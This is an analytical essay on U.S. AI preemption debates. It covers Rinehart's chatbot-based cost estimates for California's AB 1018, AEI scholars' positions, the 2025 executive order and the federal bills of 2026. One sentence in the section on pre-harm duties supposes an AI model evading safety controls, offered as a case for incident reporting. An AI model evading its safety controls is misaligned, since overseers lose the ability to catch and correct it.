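Rinehart's largest figures were for AB 1018, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill defined an automated decision system in almost the same words as the moratorium. The July 2025 version covered decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care, utilities, legal services and much else. Developers would have had to assess their systems every year and, from 2030, submit to outside audits. Businesses using the systems would have had to tell people about them, let most people ask for a human decision instead, and hear appeals.

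For *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart added Gemini to the three chatbots and let each supply its own wage rates. Their estimates of the cost per firm over ten years ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, with most between $2 million and $6 million. To count the firms, he asked the chatbots which industries the bill would affect and matched their answers to California's business statistics. Even if only 5% of those businesses had to comply, he wrote, the costs "may very well be in the trillions".

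The per-firm totals do not follow from the yearly costs he reported. The highest first-year cost was $132,000, Claude's upper estimate for a developer. If that doubled in the second year and stayed there, the ten-year total would be $2.5 million before discounting, less than a third of the $8.3 million he gave. The error from March would explain the gap. If he repeated it, the typical cost per firm would be about $200,000 to $600,000 over ten years, and the cost to the whole economy would be hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions.

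This would weaken one of his main examples. Rinehart suggested that a community bank might give up automated credit scoring, and so lend less to underserved customers, rather than spend $3 million on compliance. The bank would be less likely to give up the scoring if the cost were about $300,000 spread over a decade.

Rinehart disclosed several other weaknesses. The highest estimate per firm was 13 times the lowest. Gemini gave no hours for the audits. Grok's breakdown of wages averages $79.50 an hour, but Grok used $70 and $65 in its calculations. Rinehart also warned that his economy-wide figures were sure to be too high, because he matched the chatbots' answers to broad industry categories that included businesses the bill would not have regulated. However, the estimates also assumed one automated system per firm, which would make them too low for the many firms that use several.

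The state's own fiscal analysis, which Rinehart quoted, is better evidence that AB 1018 would have been expensive. According to the analysis, the bill could cost state agencies alone hundreds of millions of dollars a year. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million initially and then about $24 million a year. The State Water Board warned that the bill's definition might cover Excel workbooks. Agencies have reason to estimate high when a bill would give them more work, but they know their own systems. A large hospital network could also plausibly spend far more than the typical firm in Rinehart's estimate.

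In September 2025, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill to the following year to allow more talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to LAist. Legislators later narrowed it. The version of 28 August 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, excludes spreadsheets and no longer covers decisions about utilities or legal services. Its official summary lists instructions, notices and appeals, but no audits.

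Business groups still opposed it. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) labeled the bill a "cost driver" because it covered software that only assists human decisions and kept the notices and appeals. On 1 September, GovBuddy listed it as awaiting a vote in the full Senate, and the session has since ended. Newsom signed a separate bill on automated workplace decisions, SB 947, according to Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

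### What the estimates can support

Rinehart never compared the chatbots' estimates of hours with the time real firms spend, so correcting the arithmetic would not make the estimates reliable. He drew on a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. Park's team based each simulation on an interview with the person and measured how well it reproduced that person's attitudes and behavior. Rinehart based his simulated compliance officers on a prompt and had no real answers to check them against.

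He could test the method by asking chatbots to estimate the hours for an older law whose costs firms have already recorded. California's and Colorado's new rules will offer another test after they take effect in January 2027. Until someone runs such a test, agreement among the chatbots is weak evidence, since their developers trained them on much of the same text.

Rinehart anticipated criticism of his figures by arguing that official estimates are weakly grounded too. He cited a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office examined 200 official estimates of paperwork and found that agencies had not converted the hours into dollars in 76 of them. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgment, and their internal reviews missed large errors.

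This is a fair criticism, and it applies to California's estimate of hours for automated decisions, which the economists based on their own judgment. But the auditors found errors in both directions. One agency had underestimated a cost by as much as $270 million, and another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high. The audit is a reason to distrust official figures, but not to assume they are usually too low.

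The official economists and Rinehart also had to guess how much work the rules would take years ahead. AI can already draft much of the documentation these laws require, so complying in later years may take less time than the chatbots predicted in 2025.

None of Rinehart's figures include benefits. In March he acknowledged that the costs might be justified. In September he suggested that the cost of requiring human oversight might already be close to outweighing its benefits, but he did not estimate the benefits. To do that, he would have needed to know how often automated systems wrongly turn people down for jobs or loans, how many of those mistakes an appeal would correct, and what the corrections are worth.

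Rinehart's figures also don't measure the cost of a patchwork of state laws, because he estimated the cost of each law separately. Suppose a firm needs 400 hours to comply with one state's law and another 100 to adapt that work to a second state's. A single national law with the same duties would still take 400 hours, so the patchwork adds only 100. The moratorium would have saved the firm all 500 hours, but only by suspending both laws without replacing them. His estimates are therefore more relevant to whether governments should regulate AI this way than to whether Congress or the states should do it.

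## What did AEI scholars want after the vote, and what became of preemption?

A week after the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, AEI published a response by Jim Harper, another of its scholars. He agreed with Rinehart that state AI laws were harmful, but he wanted neither the states nor Congress to regulate AI as such. The White House and Republicans in Congress kept looking for ways to override the state laws. By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

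### Harper's argument

In AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (8 July 2025), Harper accepted the economic case against state AI laws, which is that companies offer AI products nationally or globally, and when states regulate them unevenly, compliance costs grow out of proportion to the protection people get. But Harper usually defends the states against Washington, and he placed himself in the "mushy middle" on preemption. He and Geoff Manne had earlier written about using contracts, rather than preemption, to avoid burdensome state rules.

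Harper's main objection was that legislators cannot define what they are trying to regulate. Colorado's 2024 act defined an AI system as any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs" it receives how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Harper challenged readers to explain how that definition excludes a light switch. He called AI "a marketing term, not a technology", and argued that laws that use the term end up covering any decision made with a computer's help. Businesses, in his view, then pay lawyers to interpret the statutes instead of improving their products.

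Harper's light switch is a weak example because a switch does not infer anything. He also mocked the phrase "explicit or implicit objective" as meaningless, but programmers write some objectives into a system directly, while others emerge from its training data. His broader worry has better support, because California legislators had to exclude spreadsheets from AB 1018 by name.

Some AI laws clearly exclude ordinary software such as spreadsheets. New York's RAISE bill, for example, applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. But a federal law that stops states from regulating AI must also define AI, and the House moratorium's definition was broad enough to include conventional credit scores.

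Harper wanted technology-neutral regulation, which forbids a harmful outcome whatever tool caused it. He wrote that the law already prohibits killing people, whether with a hammer, a car or a machine that runs AI, and that it should prohibit discrimination in the same way. He thought a federal AI law would be no better than a state one, and that Congress would be slower to correct it. Colorado's experience supports him on this last point, since its legislators replaced their act two years after passing it.

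### Duties that apply before harm

The best reply to Harper is that some duties must apply before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a company worth $50 billion builds a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to that much to society. But a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company's own expected loss is only $5 million, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to spend more than that. A law that requires testing can make up for the missing incentive.

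Incident reporting is another example. If a developer catches its model evading safety controls before any damage occurs, a law that only punishes harm doesn't require the developer to tell anyone. Other developers may then repeat the mistake.

Harper could answer that duties like these need not mention AI. A state could require hospitals to test every diagnostic tool, whether or not it contains software. This approach works when a tool has a known use. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer may have to manage serious risks before any customer has chosen a use for it.

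Harper called the danger of AI killing people "tiny but grossly hyped" and predicted that laws like New York's would delay life-extending inventions and so cause more deaths than they prevented. He did not estimate either number, and his prediction is less convincing for the milder law that New York eventually enacted.

State legislators had plainly rejected the view that existing law was enough, and Just Security cited nearly 100 measures in 38 states as evidence. Those measures don't show that the legislators were right, and some state laws, such as Utah's on AI fraud, merely restate older ones.

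Rinehart, by contrast, wanted Congress to write AI rules, which Harper would have considered the wrong result. The moratorium was closer to Harper's principle because it set no federal rules, a common complaint among its critics. But Harper did not endorse the moratorium, and his article did not explain how to stop states from passing laws he thought they should not pass.

### Other scholars at AEI

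Michael Strain, an AEI economist, took a position closer to Rinehart's. Writing after Trump's executive order of December 2025, he defended the White House for lobbying against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states, including Florida, Utah and Tennessee. A White House official described the contacts as routine discussions. In *Trump Is Correct*, published in National Review, Strain argued that AI could do more for long-term prosperity than anything else on the horizon, and that a patchwork of state laws could significantly slow its development and spread. He approvingly quoted the order's call for a national standard. Like Rinehart, he did not estimate the size of the slowdown.

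John Bailey viewed some state laws more favorably. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026), a report on the California, New York and Illinois laws for the most advanced models, he called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency laws impose duties on AI developers before any harm occurs, which Harper's principle rules out.

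In September 2026, Bronwyn Howell argued that industry leaders who had warned about the dangers of advanced AI should look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians (Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*). In December she added that the developers of advanced models could not be expected to manage the risks alone. According to Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, the risks in industries that use AI matter as much as those of the models themselves. Her attention to how industries use AI partly resembles Harper's approach, though he would object to AI-specific rules in any industry.

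### The attempts of July to December 2025

Supporters of preemption began planning another attempt within days of the Senate vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told them that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" was politically hopeless.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, did not propose a replacement either. Under the plan, federal agencies were to consider withholding AI-related funding from states with burdensome AI laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described this as a more limited version of preemption. The plan was a statement of policy that did not bind the states, and it could affect them only if agencies changed the terms of particular grants.

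In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill. Congress passes it every year, so members often attach measures that would be hard to pass on their own. According to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), the plan became public on 17 November, and Trump backed preemption the next day.

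The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, but Senate Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats to end debate on it. LawAI, which described the proposal as another moratorium, thought it unlikely to succeed. According to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), a preemption law looked increasingly improbable by 4 December. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* reports that Congress left preemption out of the defense bill.

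### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, by executive order. A draft leaked on 20 November, and the White House apparently paused it before Trump signed the final version on 11 December, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). In the order, Trump called for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and complained that state laws were creating a patchwork, regulating business beyond state borders and forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models.

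The executive order could not block states from enacting or enforcing AI rules, although Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, described it as doing so. A president can instruct federal agencies but generally cannot displace state law by order, as the Institute for Law & AI explained when the draft leaked. Cooley's *Showdown* reached the same conclusion about the signed version. Even a sympathetic commentary, *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, stressed that the order created no new preemption and was a stopgap until Congress acted.

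The order's practical effect therefore depended on four agencies. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, checked their progress six months later (Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*):

| Agency | Task | Progress by 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Set it up on 9 January and joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April |
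| Commerce Department | Identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for BEAD broadband money | Had published neither the list nor the funding notice, both due by 11 March |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | Still waiting for the Commerce Department's list |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws | Had missed the March deadline, though in April it promised a statement "very soon" |

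The communications commission's standard was the only item on this list that might have replaced state rules with new federal ones. The other tasks were meant to remove state laws or discourage states from passing them. An agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and Congress had never given the commission authority over AI models.

Jung counted Colorado as the task force's first win. The state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the Justice Department moved to join the case, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. But because the state agreed so quickly, the episode is weak evidence that the federal argument would succeed against a state that contested it. Jung also noted that the department had relied on a private company to bring the suit, and that each lawsuit can challenge only one law.

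One of the order's main legal theories, that state AI laws violate the Constitution's commerce clause, looks doubtful. Courts read the clause as limiting what states can do to interstate commerce even when Congress has not acted. A state could not, for example, burden out-of-state developers while exempting its own. But the best-known state laws on advanced AI do not single out companies from other states. The Institute for Law & AI predicted that those laws, and the ones named in the draft order, would probably survive such a challenge.

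By June 2026, states were regulating AI more than before, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). Legislators had moved away from broad bills that governors considered too onerous and were passing narrower ones on chatbots used by children, AI in the workplace and catastrophic risks.

### The return to Congress in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a national standard in their place. The framework was a recommendation and would have no legal force unless Congress enacted it.

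Senator Blackburn, whose opposition had defeated the 2025 compromise, released a draft that month called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would set federal rules and override conflicting state laws, in line with what she had asked for in 2025.

A bill from Senators Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, in charge of helping agencies develop voluntary practices for AI. Jung argued that this could displace state laws without explicitly preempting them, by letting federal agencies occupy the whole field. Courts sometimes infer preemption when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules. Voluntary practices seem a weak basis for that inference, and agencies would probably have to issue binding rules before a court accepted it.

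The most detailed proposal came on 4 June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft and a guide from Trahan's office to the laws it would displace:

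| State rules | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Preempted |
| Part of California's SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content | Preempted |
| Safety rules for the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois | "Federalized", with similar federal duties in their place |
| Rules on the use or deployment of AI | Left in force |
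| Generally applicable laws | Left in force |

Unlike the moratorium, this draft offered a substantial replacement. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model could foreseeably kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect their models from theft, respond to safety incidents and manage the risks of using the models internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

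The draft would have done little about the patchwork Rinehart described. Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions mainly concern how businesses use AI, so most of their provisions would have stayed in force. Many other state laws would have survived too. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills from the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most do not regulate how developers build AI systems.

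The line between development and use could still cause disputes. If a state bars companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the rule governs a product in use, but a developer may have to change the model's training to comply. The developer could then argue that the state was regulating development. AI safety groups feared that the preemption would reach further than its sponsors intended.

Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from going beyond the federal rules as new harms appeared. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states. A House commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for discussion, and one of the commission's leaders, the North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, opposed any preemption of the states.

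Jung reported that the AI company Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favor. In October, however, Politico published a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress that would have overridden some state laws. The company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

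In September the House's party leaders still disagreed about whether Congress should regulate AI. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted developers to slow down voluntarily if they thought it necessary, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate legislation, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw this as an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept. A month earlier, Londono had argued in *The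 Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute."

The leading proposals have moved the other way. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major plans to regulate the most advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the government evaluate models and let it block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they would require:

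- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to others.

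These plans would add a federal minimum without removing or fully replacing state rules. A developer would have to meet both the federal minimum and any stricter state requirement. Trahan's position is the most striking, because her draft with Obernolte six months earlier would have preempted state laws on model development.

None of the three plans is law. The executive order is still in place, and the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since Trump signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
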